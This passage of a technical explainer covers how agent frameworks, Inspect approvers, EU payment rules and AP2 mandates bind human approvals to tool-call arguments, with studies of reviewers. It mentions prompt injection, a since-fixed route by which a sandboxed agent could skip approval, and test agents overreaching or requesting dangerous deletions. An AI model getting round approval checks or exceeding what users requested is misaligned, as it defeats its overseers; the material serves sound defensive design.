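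The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol has a stricter rule for a similar situation. A tool server can pause a call to request more information, give the application some saved state, and receive that state back with the answer. The server must treat the returned state as if an attacker controlled it. If the state affects authorization, the server must protect it against changes and reject any state that fails verification. It should also include the authenticated user's identity and a short expiry time in the state, and check both on return.

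Model Context Protocol's *request_state* describes code that does part of this for Python developers. The code seals the state before it leaves the server and verifies it when it comes back. The rule covers a server's request for information, not a reviewer's approval, but a pending transfer held in the browser needs the same protection. An edit needs more protection because the server has no earlier copy of the new arguments to compare them with, so it has to rely on authenticating the reviewer and checking what they entered.

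Expiry times limit how long an attacker can use a stolen approval. By default, ai-tool-guard rejects a decision that arrives more than five minutes after the request. That may be too short for a manager who answers once a day, so the developer has to balance security against the time reviewers need.

The server also has to prevent anyone from using an approval twice. TanStack warns that its default setup has no replay protection, so resending an approved $20 transfer could cause a second payment. Editing makes accidental repeats harder to recognize because the second submission may have different arguments. For example, a reviewer might change a transfer to $12 and approve it, lose the connection before seeing a confirmation, then decide that $15 is right and submit again.

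AG-UI's *Interrupts*, which describes the communication standard TanStack AI uses for approvals, requires that resending an identical reply be safe. The reply for $15 isn't identical to the one for $12, so this rule doesn't cover it. A server that treated it as a new approval could make both payments and send Ada $27. The server should accept only one decision for each request ID, even if a later reply has different arguments.

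### Recording who wrote what

A company needs both versions of an edited call to tell whether a wrong amount came from the model or the reviewer. AG-UI puts the model's proposal in the first run, the edit in the reviewer's reply, and the result in the second run, which doesn't repeat the arguments. An application that keeps only the tool calls and their results could therefore show a $120 proposal followed by a successful transfer, even though the reviewer had changed the amount to $12.

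OWASP's *2. Input threats* suggests that logs include the tool's name, its arguments, the identity behind the call and whether a human approved it. For an edited transfer, a useful record might look like this:

```json
{
  "call_id": "call-1",
  "proposed_by": "model",
  "proposed": { "recipient": "Ada", "amount": 120 },
  "edited_by": "bookkeeper-17",
  "ran": { "recipient": "Ada", "amount": 12 }
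}
```

The tool can't produce this record itself because TanStack gives it the final arguments in the same form whether or not a reviewer changed them. The server code that handles the approval has to record the edit. It should take `edited_by` from the reviewer's login and ignore any name in the reply.

### When editing gives the reviewer no new power

Defenders of editing can reply that many reviewers could carry out the action without the agent. Someone using a chat assistant in their own banking app can already open the transfer page and send Ada any amount the bank allows, so editing the agent's proposal is just a quicker way to do it. An attacker who has taken over their login could use the transfer page too.

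This is a good argument if the server treats the edited transfer like one the user entered by hand, with the same limits and any extra confirmation for a new recipient. If the bank normally sends a code to the user's phone before paying someone new, an edit that changes the recipient should also trigger a code. Otherwise the agent's approval screen becomes an easier route for an attacker than the ordinary transfer page.

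The argument fails when the agent has more power than the reviewer. Suppose the agent can pay anyone from the company's account, and the bookkeeper can approve its payments but can't start one. A dishonest bookkeeper who can only approve or reject has to wait for the agent to propose a payment they can profit from. If they can also edit the arguments, they can turn any $20 payment into a $900 payment to a friend. Authentication doesn't help, because the reply does come from the bookkeeper.

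The company could limit the bookkeeper's edits, for example by having the server let them lower an amount but not raise it, or choose only from recipients the company has already paid. ai-tool-guard's sample edit narrows a call in this way, changing a command that deletes every record to one that deletes at most 100 test records. An attacker who could only lower an amount might leave an invoice partly unpaid, but couldn't steal more than the agent had proposed to spend. But these limits would also block some useful corrections, such as adding a new supplier.

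Attackers can also forge a yes or no, as the defenders say and the AI SDK's earlier flaw showed. This is a reason for servers to sign or store pending calls, because a forged "yes" can then run only what the model proposed. Accepting edits would again give attackers more options.

Neither design protects a reviewer who misunderstands the call. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* warns that material shown in review interfaces can mislead reviewers.

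### Allowing edits for some tools

Like LangChain, the data and AI platform described in Dataiku's *Human approval* lets developers allow editing for individual tools. Once they turn on approval in a tool's settings, they can also turn on editing.

With AG-UI, the server can decide for each request whether the reviewer can edit the arguments. It sends the browser a description of the replies it expects, and the browser may offer an edit form only if that description includes `editedArgs`. The server could let the account's owner edit but not an independent approver, even for the same tool.

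The server still has to enforce the choice. AG-UI says only that an agent "may" check a reply against the description. Its sample description for a yes-or-no approval also doesn't forbid extra fields, so a reply that included `editedArgs` would still pass under the rules of JSON Schema. A server that shouldn't accept edits should refuse any reply that contains them, even if its own page never shows an edit form. OWASP's general rule for payments is that altering the data a client sends should never change the result of an authorization.

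Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires servers to validate all tool inputs and control access. It doesn't mention editing a call, but these requirements apply to the arguments the server receives, whether the model or a reviewer wrote them.

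## Inspect lets programs edit calls but not people at the terminal

Inspect is the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing AI models and agents. Programs that review an agent's tool calls in Inspect can change the arguments, but people who review them at the built-in terminal prompt can only run a call, refuse it or stop the test.

A good edit in a product gets the user's task done, but researchers testing a model also want to know what it would have done without the edit, so the log has to separate the model's actions from the reviewer's.

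### Five decisions and a chain of approvers

In Inspect, anything that reviews a tool call is an approver, whether it asks a person or runs a program. It returns one of five decisions:

| Decision | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Approve | Inspect runs the call |
| Modify | Inspect runs a substitute call that the approver supplies |
| Reject | Inspect doesn't run the call, and sends the model a refusal with an explanation |
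| Escalate | The next approver in the chain decides |
| Terminate | Inspect ends the current sample, meaning this run of one test case |

Developers list the approvers in order in a policy file, with the tools that each one handles. Suppose researchers want to test how carefully an agent cleans up files. They could use this policy:

```yaml
approvers:
  - name: evaltools/drafts_only
    tools: "delete_files"

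  - name: human
    tools: "delete_files"

  - name: auto
    tools: "*"
```

The first approver, a program the researchers wrote, handles the deletions it recognizes and escalates the rest to a person. Inspect rejects any call that no approver handles, so the last approver, `auto`, approves calls to all other tools. A policy can also depend on the arguments. In one example from UK AISI, a person reviews an agent's mouse clicks and key presses, while Inspect automatically approves its other actions on the computer.

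UK AISI's *Approvers* explains how to publish an approver in a Python package so that other researchers can name it in their policy files.

### Why the operator can't modify a call

The built-in human approver offers approve, reject and terminate. Developers can change this list, but if they add "modify", Inspect drops it with a warning. If "modify" is the only choice, Inspect raises an error. UK AISI's reason is that "an operator has no way to enter a modified tool call".

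UK AISI added approval to Inspect on October 11, 2024. In April 2026, UK AISI's technical reference *inspect_ai.approval* listed "modify" as a possible decision but not as one of the human approver's default choices. Developers could still add it until October 9, 2026, when UK AISI removed the option.

The same entry in UK AISI's changelog records a second fix. Before it, Inspect ran the original call if an approver chose to modify it but supplied no new version. An operator at the terminal could never supply one, so choosing "modify" would apparently have run the call they wanted to change. The result would have been the same as in Cursor, where people's edits did not change the command that ran.

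UK AISI labeled this change a "Bugfix", although it labels some other changes "Security", and it gives no security argument for preventing people from editing. Inspect therefore only weakly supports the view that human edits are dangerous. It better supports removing a button that can't work.

People can still edit calls through a custom approver with its own interface. Asteroid's *Getting Started with Inspect AI* describes a web page where a reviewer can correct a proposed action before it runs. Asteroid's approver can also have the model write several versions of a call for the reviewer to choose from, which helps only if one of them is right. With the misaddressed quote, a salesperson might see one email to Maria Lopez and another to Maria Lopes, and pick the second without typing an address. Asteroid's guide is older than UK AISI's October 2026 changes, so developers should test the editing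 feature with a current version of Inspect.

### How a program edits a call

Inspect gives an approver the tool call, the message the model wrote with it, the conversation so far and a version of the call formatted for display. The approver edits the call by returning a new one.

Suppose the agent's task is to clear out old drafts. As in the Cursor example, the drafts are in a folder inside `reports`, which also contains signed reports. The `delete_files` tool takes one argument, `request`, with two fields:

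```python
class DeleteRequest(BaseModel):
    folder: str
    recursive: bool = True
```

The `recursive` field controls whether the tool also deletes subfolders. If the model leaves it out, the tool uses the default, `True`. This approver narrows any attempt to delete the whole `reports` folder:

```python
@approver
def drafts_only() -> Approver:
    async def approve(message, call, view, history):
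        if call.arguments["request"]["folder"] != "reports":
            return Approval(decision="escalate")

        new_call = deepcopy(call)
        new_call.arguments["request"]["folder"] = "reports/drafts"
        return Approval(
            decision="modify",
            modified=new_call,
            explanation="Limited the deletion to drafts."
        )

    return approve
```

The `deepcopy` line makes a separate copy of the call to edit. If an approver changes the original call and then approves it, Inspect doesn't run it. Without this rule, an edit could look like an ordinary approval in the log.

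The testers in Anthropic's experiment seemed to get tired after 50 prompts, which isn't a problem for a program. But a program handles only the cases its author expected. This one would narrow the deletion even if the user had asked the agent to delete the whole folder. It also wouldn't recognize `./reports` as the same folder, though it would escalate that call to a person.

Some programs review calls without editing them. Meridian Labs describes an approver for Petri, a testing tool in which an auditor model tries out situations on a target model. The approver scores the auditor's messages for realism from 0 to 1. By default, it rejects any message that scores below 0.6 and tells the auditor why it looked like a test and how to improve it. The auditor then writes a new version, so the approver doesn't have to.

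If Petri's approver fails to produce a valid score, it approves the call. This probably only makes the test less realistic, but using the same rule in an approver that reviews deletions would be reckless.

### Edits that Inspect refuses

Inspect checks the model's arguments against the tool's schema before any approver sees them. It also converts them to the types the tool uses, which can fill in missing values. The folder deletion goes through these steps:

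1. The model asks to delete `reports` and doesn't mention `recursive`.
2. Inspect fills in the default, so the approver sees `reports` with `recursive` set to true.
3. The approver returns a new call.
4. Inspect converts the new arguments to the tool's types and back again, then compares the result with what the approver returned.
5. If they match exactly, Inspect runs the tool.

The sample approver passes this check because its copy includes `recursive`. Suppose its author had built the new arguments from scratch instead:

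```json
{ "request": { "folder": "reports/drafts" } }
```

These arguments fit the schema, because `recursive` is optional. But when Inspect converts them, it fills in the default again:

```json
{ "request": { "folder": "reports/drafts", "recursive": true } }
```

The two versions don't match, so Inspect refuses to run the call.

Inspect makes the author state the value of `recursive`, even though the second version is probably what the author wanted. The author might have left the argument out thinking that the tool would then keep the subfolders, when it would delete them. TanStack AI also requires a full set of arguments, but its schema check doesn't catch an optional argument that a reviewer leaves out by accident.

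The conversion check can also stop a call that nobody edited. Some programs store passwords in a type that shows only asterisks when converted to text. Without the check, an approver would see the asterisks and the tool would receive them instead of the password, so Inspect reports an error. For a few tools, the converted arguments no longer fit the tool's own schema, perhaps because a number has become text. An approver can approve calls to those tools but can't modify them.

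Inspect also handles two mistakes in the approver's answer:

- **The new call names a different tool or has a different ID.** Inspect runs neither call and the sample fails with an error. UK AISI treats this as a bug in the approver, so it doesn't ask the model to deal with it. LangChain's per-call mode also keeps the tool's name fixed.
- **The approver chooses "modify" but supplies no new call.** Inspect treats the decision as a rejection and explains the problem to the model.

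All these checks test whether the tool runs what the approver chose, so a bad choice can pass them. UK AISI doesn't describe sending an edited call back through the chain, so a program that changes a payment would have to check the new amount against any limits itself, as it would in TanStack AI.

Older versions of Inspect lack some of these protections. On October 6, 2026, UK AISI changed Inspect so that an edit naming a different tool fails the sample. Before that, Inspect could run the wrong call. On October 28, UK AISI fixed a fault that could show approvers arguments before they were validated, or in a different form from the one the tool would use.

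### What the log keeps

Inspect's log consists of separate records, called events, for the model's output, the approver's decision and the tool's run. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event* lists the fields in each. After the approver narrows the deletion, the log contains four versions of the call:

| Version of the call | Where it is in the log | Folder | `recursive` |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the model proposed | The model's output | `reports` | Not given |
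| What the approver saw | `call` in the approval event | `reports` | True |
| What the approver substituted | `modified` in the approval event | `reports/drafts` | True |
| What ran | `arguments` in the tool event | `reports/drafts` | True |

The first two versions differ because Inspect filled in the default. If the tool deleted too many subfolders, a researcher could see that the model's call didn't specify this. The approval event also has the approver's name and a field for an explanation, which LangChain's default edit notice lacks.

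Suppose the researchers run the test 100 times. The model tries to delete the whole `reports` folder in 12 of the runs, and the approver narrows the call every time, so the signed reports survive all 100 runs. Someone who checked only the folder, or only the tool events, would conclude that the model had never put the reports at risk, even though the model's output shows the 12 attempts.

A company planning to use the model with this approver would care that no reports were lost, while one planning to use the model without the approver would care that it made a dangerous request in 12% of runs.

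The edit can also affect the rest of the run, because the model continues from the result of an action it didn't choose. UK AISI describes giving the model an explanation after a call is rejected but doesn't mention telling it when a call has been edited. Researchers who edit calls during a test should check what the model receives. If the model tries to delete `reports` again, it may be reacting to a result that nobody explained, which is what lesong36 thought happened in LangChain.

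When an approver chooses "modify" without supplying a new call, Inspect rejects the call but still logs the decision as "modify". A researcher counting edits should therefore count only the approval events that contain a substitute call. In logs from before October 6, 2026, the tool events didn't record the edited arguments, so the researcher should get those from the approval events as well.

### Agents that run their own tools

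Inspect can also test agents that have their own harness, such as Claude Code. It doesn't run these agents' tools but reviews each model response before passing it to the agent. If an approver modifies a call, the agent receives the new arguments and has no obvious way to tell that the model didn't write them. This resembles LangChain's earlier practice of rewriting the transcript, but Inspect's log keeps both the original call and the substitute.

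The log is less complete for these agents because Inspect doesn't record a tool event when the agent runs a tool itself. An approval shows that the agent had permission, but not that the tool ran. For example, if the model proposes an email and a deletion in the same response, and the approver accepts the email but rejects the deletion, Inspect discards both and asks the model to try again. The log still contains an approval for the email, which the agent never sent. Approvals by `auto` don't appear at all, so researchers who want a record of every decision need to use a different approver.

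The conversion check is missing too. Approvers get the arguments as the agent supplies them, so a substitute wouldn't fail just because it leaves out `recursive`.

Researchers often confine an agent to a sandbox, but Inspect runs some of the agent's tools outside it, on the host computer. Inspect has a stricter rule for these tools. By default, it runs one only if the model proposed the call, only once per proposal, and only with the approved arguments. If an approver has narrowed a deletion to `reports/drafts`, the agent can't use that approval to delete all of `reports`. Developers can therefore let approvers edit these calls and still bind each approval to the approved arguments.

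In this case, the check has to work even if the agent under test tries to bypass it. Before a fix on September 2, 2026, a sandboxed agent could avoid approval by directly contacting the service that ran the host tools. The new check blocked legitimate calls from agents that used different names for the tools, so UK AISI loosened it on September 17 as a stopgap and restored it on September 25. Developers can still turn it off for a group of tools, and Inspect then runs any call the agent sends to those tools.

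## Payment rules that void an approval when the details change

EU law requires banks to tie a customer's approval of an online payment to one amount and one payee, and a change to either makes the approval invalid. Makers of agent software mostly decide for themselves what an approval covers. A bank transfer is much like a tool call, since in both cases software holds an action with a few arguments until a person approves it.

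### Dynamic linking

EU law calls this rule dynamic linking. It is in Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), and it applies to remote electronic payments that need strong customer authentication. For that, the payer has to prove their identity in at least two ways, such as with a password and a phone, or a phone and a fingerprint. This produces an authentication code, and Article 5 sets four requirements:

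1. The payer knows the amount and the payee.
2. The code is specific to the amount and payee the payer agreed to.
3. The code the bank accepts matches that original amount and payee.
4. Any change to the amount or the payee invalidates the code.

The bank must also protect the payment details, and whatever it displays to the payer, against tampering at every stage. Otherwise, a payer could see €12 on the screen while generating a valid code for €120. Cursor's users had a similar problem when the screen showed their edited command but the harness ran a different one.

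### Why €12 can't become €120

The regulation lets the bank choose the technology, which could be one-time passwords, digital signatures or another cryptographic method. A simplified example with small numbers shows how a code can depend on the payment.

Suppose a customer wants to send €12 to Ada, who is payee number 58. The customer's banking app and the bank share two secret numbers, 7341 and 2917. The app multiplies the amount by the first and the payee number by the second, adds the results and keeps the last four digits:

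```text
12 × 7341 + 58 × 2917 = 257278
code: 7278
```

The app sends the bank the payment and the code. The bank repeats the calculation with the amount and payee it received, and makes the payment only if it gets the same code.

| What the bank receives | The bank's calculation | Code it expects | Code it received | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| €12 to payee 58 | 257278 | 7278 | 7278 | Accepted |
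| €120 to payee 58 | 1050106 | 0106 | 7278 | Refused |
| €12 to payee 59 | 260195 | 0195 | 7278 | Refused |

An attacker who adds a zero to the amount before the payment reaches the bank also needs the code 0106, and can't calculate it without the secret numbers. Article 4 of the regulation limits guessing by requiring a block after at most five failed attempts in a row. Five guesses have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding a four-digit code, and about a 1 in 200,000 chance of finding a six-digit code.

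A real bank needs a much stronger calculation. Someone who saw a few of these toy codes could work out the secrets, and the regulation requires that nobody can generate one code from another. The toy code would also be the same for a second €12 payment to Ada, but the regulation allows a bank to accept each code only once. A real calculation could therefore include a number unique to each payment.

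The AI SDK's signed approvals work on the same principle but cover every argument of the tool call. Article 5 covers only the amount and the payee, so it doesn't require a new code if someone changes the payment reference from "Invoice 118" to "Invoice 119".

If the customer made a mistake and Ada's invoice is for €120, they can still correct the amount. Before they confirm the payment, they can change the number because there is no code to invalidate. Afterward, they have to confirm the new amount and get a new code.

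### Approvals that cover more than one exact payment

Customers sometimes approve a payment before anyone knows the final price, such as when an online grocer still has to weigh the vegetables. In such cases, the European Commission ties authentication to the maximum the payer has agreed to, so a customer who approves up to €100 has approved a final price of €94 but not one of €106.

A customer can also approve a series of payments with the same amount and payee. The bank must authenticate the customer when they set up or change the series, but may skip authentication for the later payments. This kind of approval is narrower than a sticky approval in OpenAI's Agents SDK, which covers later calls to the same tool whatever their arguments.

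The rule is looser when a customer approves several payments together, because the code only has to be specific to the total and the payees. If a batch pays Ada €12 and Ben €120, someone could swap the amounts without changing either, so a code that meets this rule could still be valid after the swap. The bank's separate duty to protect payment details from tampering should prevent this. A harness that lets a reviewer approve several tool calls at once would do better to bind the approval to each call's arguments separately.

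Banks may also skip authentication for some low-risk payments. One exemption covers payments of up to €30, within limits on the total value or number of payments since the last authentication, so the €12 transfer might need no code. At €120 it would not qualify, and the bank would have to authenticate the payer unless another exemption applied. The bank has to decide this from the final amount, just as a company has to apply its spending limits after a reviewer's edit.

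### The next Payment Services Regulation

The EU is replacing its payment law. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reported that the Council, which represents the member states, voted 27 to 0 on October 29 to adopt its position on the new Payment Services Regulation. A committee of the European Parliament approved the regulation on December 1, and *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (The Portugal Brief, 2026) gives December 14 as the date of the final vote.

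The regulation will take effect in stages, between 18 and 21 months after it is published, according to the Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor wire story *Ue*. If it is published soon after the vote, that means roughly mid-2028. Until then, banks still have to follow the existing rules.

Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* explains that the new regulation clarifies when banks must apply strong authentication, including for payments that a merchant starts. This doesn't in itself change what a payer's approval covers, but a company designing a payment system for 2028 should check the final wording on amounts and payees instead of assuming that Article 5 will carry over unchanged.

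Other parts of the regulation address fraud that dynamic linking can't prevent. A customer who believes a fake call from their bank may use a valid code to approve exactly the payment the thief wants. The Portugal Brief reports that banks will have to refund victims of this fraud, subject to conditions, and check the payee's name against the account number for every transfer. The name check could also catch honest mistakes, such as a transfer to Maria Lopes with Maria Lopez's account number.

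### Maker-checker

Dynamic linking protects what a payer approved, whether the payer is a person or a company, but it doesn't specify which of a company's employees have to agree to a payment. Banks and many other companies handle this with a control called maker-checker, in which one person, the maker, enters a transaction and a different person, the checker, approves it. This is meant to prevent anyone from moving money alone, by mistake or on purpose.

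Suppose a clerk enters a payment of €120 to Ada. The manager checks the invoice, sees that the amount should be €12 and corrects it.

| Version | Who wrote it | Who else has checked it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| €120, as entered | The clerk | Nobody |
| €12, after the manager's edit | The manager | Nobody |
| €12, after a fresh approval | The manager | The clerk or another manager |

If the manager could edit and approve in one step, the company would make a payment that only one person had seen in its final form. The manager became the payment's maker instead of its checker when they changed the amount, so someone else now has to check it. The clerk could check it if the company lets clerks approve payments, because two people would then have agreed to the same €12.

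This is useful even for an obvious correction, because people who mistype a number usually think they typed it correctly. The manager could also send the payment back with a comment for the clerk to fix, which is equivalent to rejecting a tool call with feedback. The clerk would remain the maker, so the manager could approve the new version.

For an AI agent, a harness could apply maker-checker and binding in the same test:

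```python
def may_run(call, approval):
    return (
        approval.person != call.author
        and approval.fingerprint == fingerprint(call.arguments)
    )
```

The `author` is the person who asked the agent for the payment or, if someone has edited the call, the editor. The `fingerprint` is a hash of the arguments, so an approval of €120 doesn't match a payment of €12. If the manager edits the amount, the `author` condition prevents the manager from approving the payment, and the `fingerprint` condition prevents anyone from reusing an earlier approval.

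Recording the model as the author would be a mistake. If the clerk asked the agent to pay Ada and then approved the agent's call, the record would name a different author and approver even though only one person was involved.

A customer who edits a transfer from their own account may make the payment alone, so the edit must meet the second condition but not the first. Whether an edit needs another person's approval therefore depends partly on whether the reviewer is the user or an independent approver.

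### What a mandate covers when an agent shops

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 as a standard for purchases by AI agents. In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that develops login standards, said it would draw on AP2 and a similar system from Mastercard to create standards for agents' payments.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires two signed authorizations, called mandates, for each purchase. The first covers what the user is buying. According to AP2's *Checkout Mandate*, it contains the merchant-signed order and its hash. The sample order lists the item, quantity, price, total, and shipping and return policies. The second mandate covers the payment. AP2's *Payment Mandate* requires it to specify the payee, the amount and currency, the means of payment and the hash of the order. The hash links the two mandates, so nobody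 can use the payment mandate for a different order.

If the user is present, they approve the exact order and payment on a screen that no language model controls. The merchant then checks that the hash matches its latest version of the order. If the price has risen by a dollar since the user signed, the hashes differ and the purchase needs a new approval. The user can't edit the price either, because the merchant has signed it. To buy two pairs of shoes instead of one, they need to get a new order from the merchant and sign it.

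If the user will be away, they approve limits instead of an exact order. AP2 calls this an open mandate. The agent later finds an order that fits, signs it with its own key and presents it with the open mandate. The merchant and the payment companies use ordinary code, not a language model, to check the order and payment against the user's limits.

In AP2's sample purchase, the user wants a pair of limited-edition gold sneakers:

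| Detail | What the user approved | What the agent chose | What would need the user again |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price | Up to $200 | $199 | $205 |
| Item | One model, women's size 9 | The same | Size 8 |
| Quantity | One | One | Two |
| Merchant | One named shop | The same | Any other shop |
| Time | Within an hour | 13 seconds later, for the payment | The next day |

If the price fell to $180, the agent could buy the shoes without asking again. Users can give agents more freedom by listing several acceptable items or merchants, a range of dates, or a total budget for repeated purchases. A merchant unsure whether an order meets the limits can have the user come back to approve it directly.

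The agent can also vary anything the user didn't limit. The sample doesn't restrict which card the agent uses. The specification defines only two kinds of limits for an order, on the merchant and on the items, and neither covers the delivery address. An agent under an attacker's influence might therefore buy the right shoes at the right price but send them to the wrong address. Developers can define further limits, and one on the delivery address would be sensible.

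AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* treats every agent as a potential attacker because it considers prompt injection, in which hostile text changes what a model does, infeasible to prevent. The limits in a mandate are meant to cap the damage, but an agent might try to use the same mandate for two orders and spend $398 on shoes under a $200 limit. The protocol forbids agents to present a second order unless they have a receipt showing that the first failed, but payment companies may reject overlapping orders and don't have to. The EU's rule that a bank may accept a code only once is stricter.

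In one version of the protocol, the company that provides the agent signs on the user's behalf after getting their consent, so the signature doesn't come from the user's own key. The sample sneaker mandate has a key labeled as an agent provider's. In this version, the merchant has to trust the company to show the user the right details and to keep the key away from the agent.

Hashes need some care too. These two lines describe the same transfer but have different hashes:

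```json
{"payee": "Ada", "amount": 12}
{"amount": 12, "payee": "Ada"}
```

UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, which covers these mandates within a wider shopping standard, requires software to put the data into one standard form first. A harness that compares hashes of a tool call's arguments should do the same, or it may reject an unchanged call.

### Edits before and after approval

All these rules let people change a payment before they approve it, but restrict changes made afterward.

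| When the change happens | Example | Does the approval cover it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before approval | The payer corrects €120 to €12, then confirms | Yes |
| In the same step as approval | The reviewer edits a tool call and presses one button to approve and run it | Yes, if the harness runs the version on the screen |
| After approval of exact details | A program changes €12 to €120 | No |
| After approval of limits | The price of the shoes falls from $199 to $180 | Yes, if the new version is within the limits |

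Strict binding therefore allows reviewers to edit a call, as long as approval comes after any edits. An edit decision in LangChain or TanStack AI can meet this condition if the harness binds the approval to the edited call and discards any approval of the original.

Anthropic's `/tmp` example fails the test because the application changes the folder after the user has approved the command. A Claude Code hook that changed the folder before the user saw the command would pass.

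The sneaker purchase shows that some changes after approval are acceptable, but only if the reviewer approved limits and something checks that the changes stay within them. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, wrote that fraud systems, dispute processes and regulators need information about what the user authorized, what the agent was allowed to do and whether the transaction stayed within those bounds. If a reviewer approved one exact call and a program later changed it, there are no bounds to check the change against.

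### Where shell commands and emails differ

A payment's amount and payee describe most of what it will do. The text of a shell command may describe very little. Suppose a reviewer approves this command, which runs a cleanup script:

```bash
./cleanup.sh
```

If someone changes the script before the command runs, the hash of the approved text still matches, but the command may now delete different files. A harness could add a hash of the script to the approval, much as a payment mandate includes a hash of the order, but the script might use other programs or delete whatever it finds in a folder at the time. For commands like this, binding works best alongside a sandbox.

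Limits are also harder to write. Software can easily check that $180 is less than $200, but it can't reliably check that a new version of an email makes the same offer in a friendlier tone, or that one shell command is no more dangerous than another. The commands `rm -rf ./reports` and `rm -rf /reports` differ by one period but may delete different folders. Some arguments do allow simple limits. For example, a developer could let an agent choose from a list of permitted email recipients and require a new approval for anyone else.

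With payments, the bank or merchant can check independently that the approval matches the payment, but a coding agent's harness often shows the command, records the approval and runs the command itself. A signature would protect the approval from tampering elsewhere, but wouldn't help if the harness signed one version of the command and ran another without checking. The check has to happen immediately before the command runs, in code that doesn't rely on the approval screen's copy.

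Requiring a fresh approval for every change would be tedious for email, because a reviewer who noticed a missing comma after approving a quote would have to approve it again. Payment law avoids some of this repetition by voiding an approval only when the amount or payee changes, but an email has no short list of details that matter. The recipient and price matter, and so can a single "not" in the body. The safest design is to tie the approval to the whole email and let the reviewer finish editing before approving it.

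## Experiments on people who edit and on models whose work is edited

No published experiment appears to have directly compared reviewers who can edit an agent's tool calls with reviewers who can only approve or reject them. Product manuals and bug reports describe how editing works and how it can fail, but not whether it leads to better results. The nearest studies gave people several kinds of control over an agent at once, let them only allow or deny its actions, or changed a model's work while it was in progress.

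### Changing an agent's plans and actions

The experiment closest to this question is *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), in which 248 people worked with an AI agent on six everyday tasks, such as changing an alarm, booking a flight and paying off a credit card. The agent, which ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote a plan and then turned each step into a call to a simulated tool.

One group of participants could edit the plan by rewriting, adding, deleting or splitting steps. A second could review each call before it ran, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. Participants who reviewed calls could let a call run, send the model feedback and get a new proposal, or choose an action from a list and enter its arguments by hand, which is a slow form of edit decision.

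The table gives the share of tasks that ended with a correct result, for all six tasks together and for three of them:

| Task | No control | Review calls | Edit the plan | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Exchange currency | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Change an alarm | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

The differences in the first row are too small to be statistically reliable, but some of the differences between tasks are large. In the trip task, the plan was correct, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who reviewed its calls could fix this, though most of them still ended up with the wrong trip. In the currency task, the plan combined two transactions into one step, and the agent carried out only one of them. Few of the people who could edit the plan got this task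 right, and nobody else did.

The alarm plan was correct from the start, so editing could only make it worse. The success rate fell from 95% to 75% among people who could edit the plan but not review the calls.

Editing can therefore repair wrong calls and spoil right ones, so whether it helps overall depends on how often the agent is right. Suppose reviewers repair 60% of wrong calls and spoil 2% of right ones. If the agent gets 95 calls out of 100 right, they repair three and spoil about two, a small gain. If it gets 98 right, they repair about one and spoil about two, which leaves more wrong calls than before. An unnecessary rejection can also lead the agent to replace a right call with a wrong one, but the reviewer sees the new call before it runs.

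Being able to edit the agent's plans made no significant difference to how much participants said they trusted the agent. Three of the six plans had flaws, and between 79% and 97% of the people who couldn't edit those plans said they trusted them. People who could edit were no better overall at telling good plans from bad ones, and were worse at it on the alarm task.

The extra control also took effort. Involvement in planning affected participants' ratings of mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and involvement in execution affected their ratings of effort. He and colleagues paid the group involved in both for 40 minutes instead of the planned 30. People with more control were less confident in the results, which may have been reasonable given how often the agent failed.

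Participants who reviewed calls entered an action by hand 445 times, gave feedback on a proposed call 91 times, and gave feedback after a call had run 163 times. This suggests that people often prefer to make a correction themselves, even when it means filling in a form. However, the agent sometimes failed to produce any valid call, and entering one by hand was then an obvious way forward.

The agent's mistakes also give some support to letting reviewers edit arguments. It failed 235 times despite having a good plan, and in about 49% of those failures it chose the right actions but got at least one argument wrong. A reviewer who noticed the wrong argument could have corrected it without changing anything else.

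The experiment can't separate the value of editing from the value of feedback, because everyone who reviewed calls could use both. GPT-3.5 Turbo is also much less capable than current models, which make fewer mistakes for reviewers to correct.

### People who can only allow or deny

Two experiments from 2026 measured how well people review an agent's actions when they can't edit them. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke a rule the user had set. Each participant used one of four approval screens:

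| What the screen displayed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The description and exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The arguments, the user's rules and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to explain the action's consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

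Only 20 people used each screen, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The gap between the last two screens, for example, could be due to chance.

These results also make editing harder to test. If a company replaces a short description with an edit form, its reviewers may catch more unsafe calls simply because they can read the arguments. A fair comparison would have to show the same arguments to reviewers who can edit and reviewers who can't.

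In two-thirds of the unsafe requests, reviewers could recognize the problem only by looking at earlier steps. In one example, the user wants to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv` and asks to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so no argument looks wrong. The reviewer can correct the call by editing it only if a file with just the totals already exists. Otherwise, the reviewer has to reject the call and ask the agent to create that file.

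In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. They spent an average of 142 seconds on these decisions, or about eight seconds per action.

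Another group could write standing rules in advance, such as never letting the agent spend money. They blocked unrequested actions at a rate about 20 percentage points lower, although they felt just as much in control. They set most of their rules to "ask" and approved many of the actions when asked. Yan added some participants to this group later, so the comparison wasn't fully randomized. Still, it suggests that giving people more control over an agent may not protect them better, and an edit button might not either.

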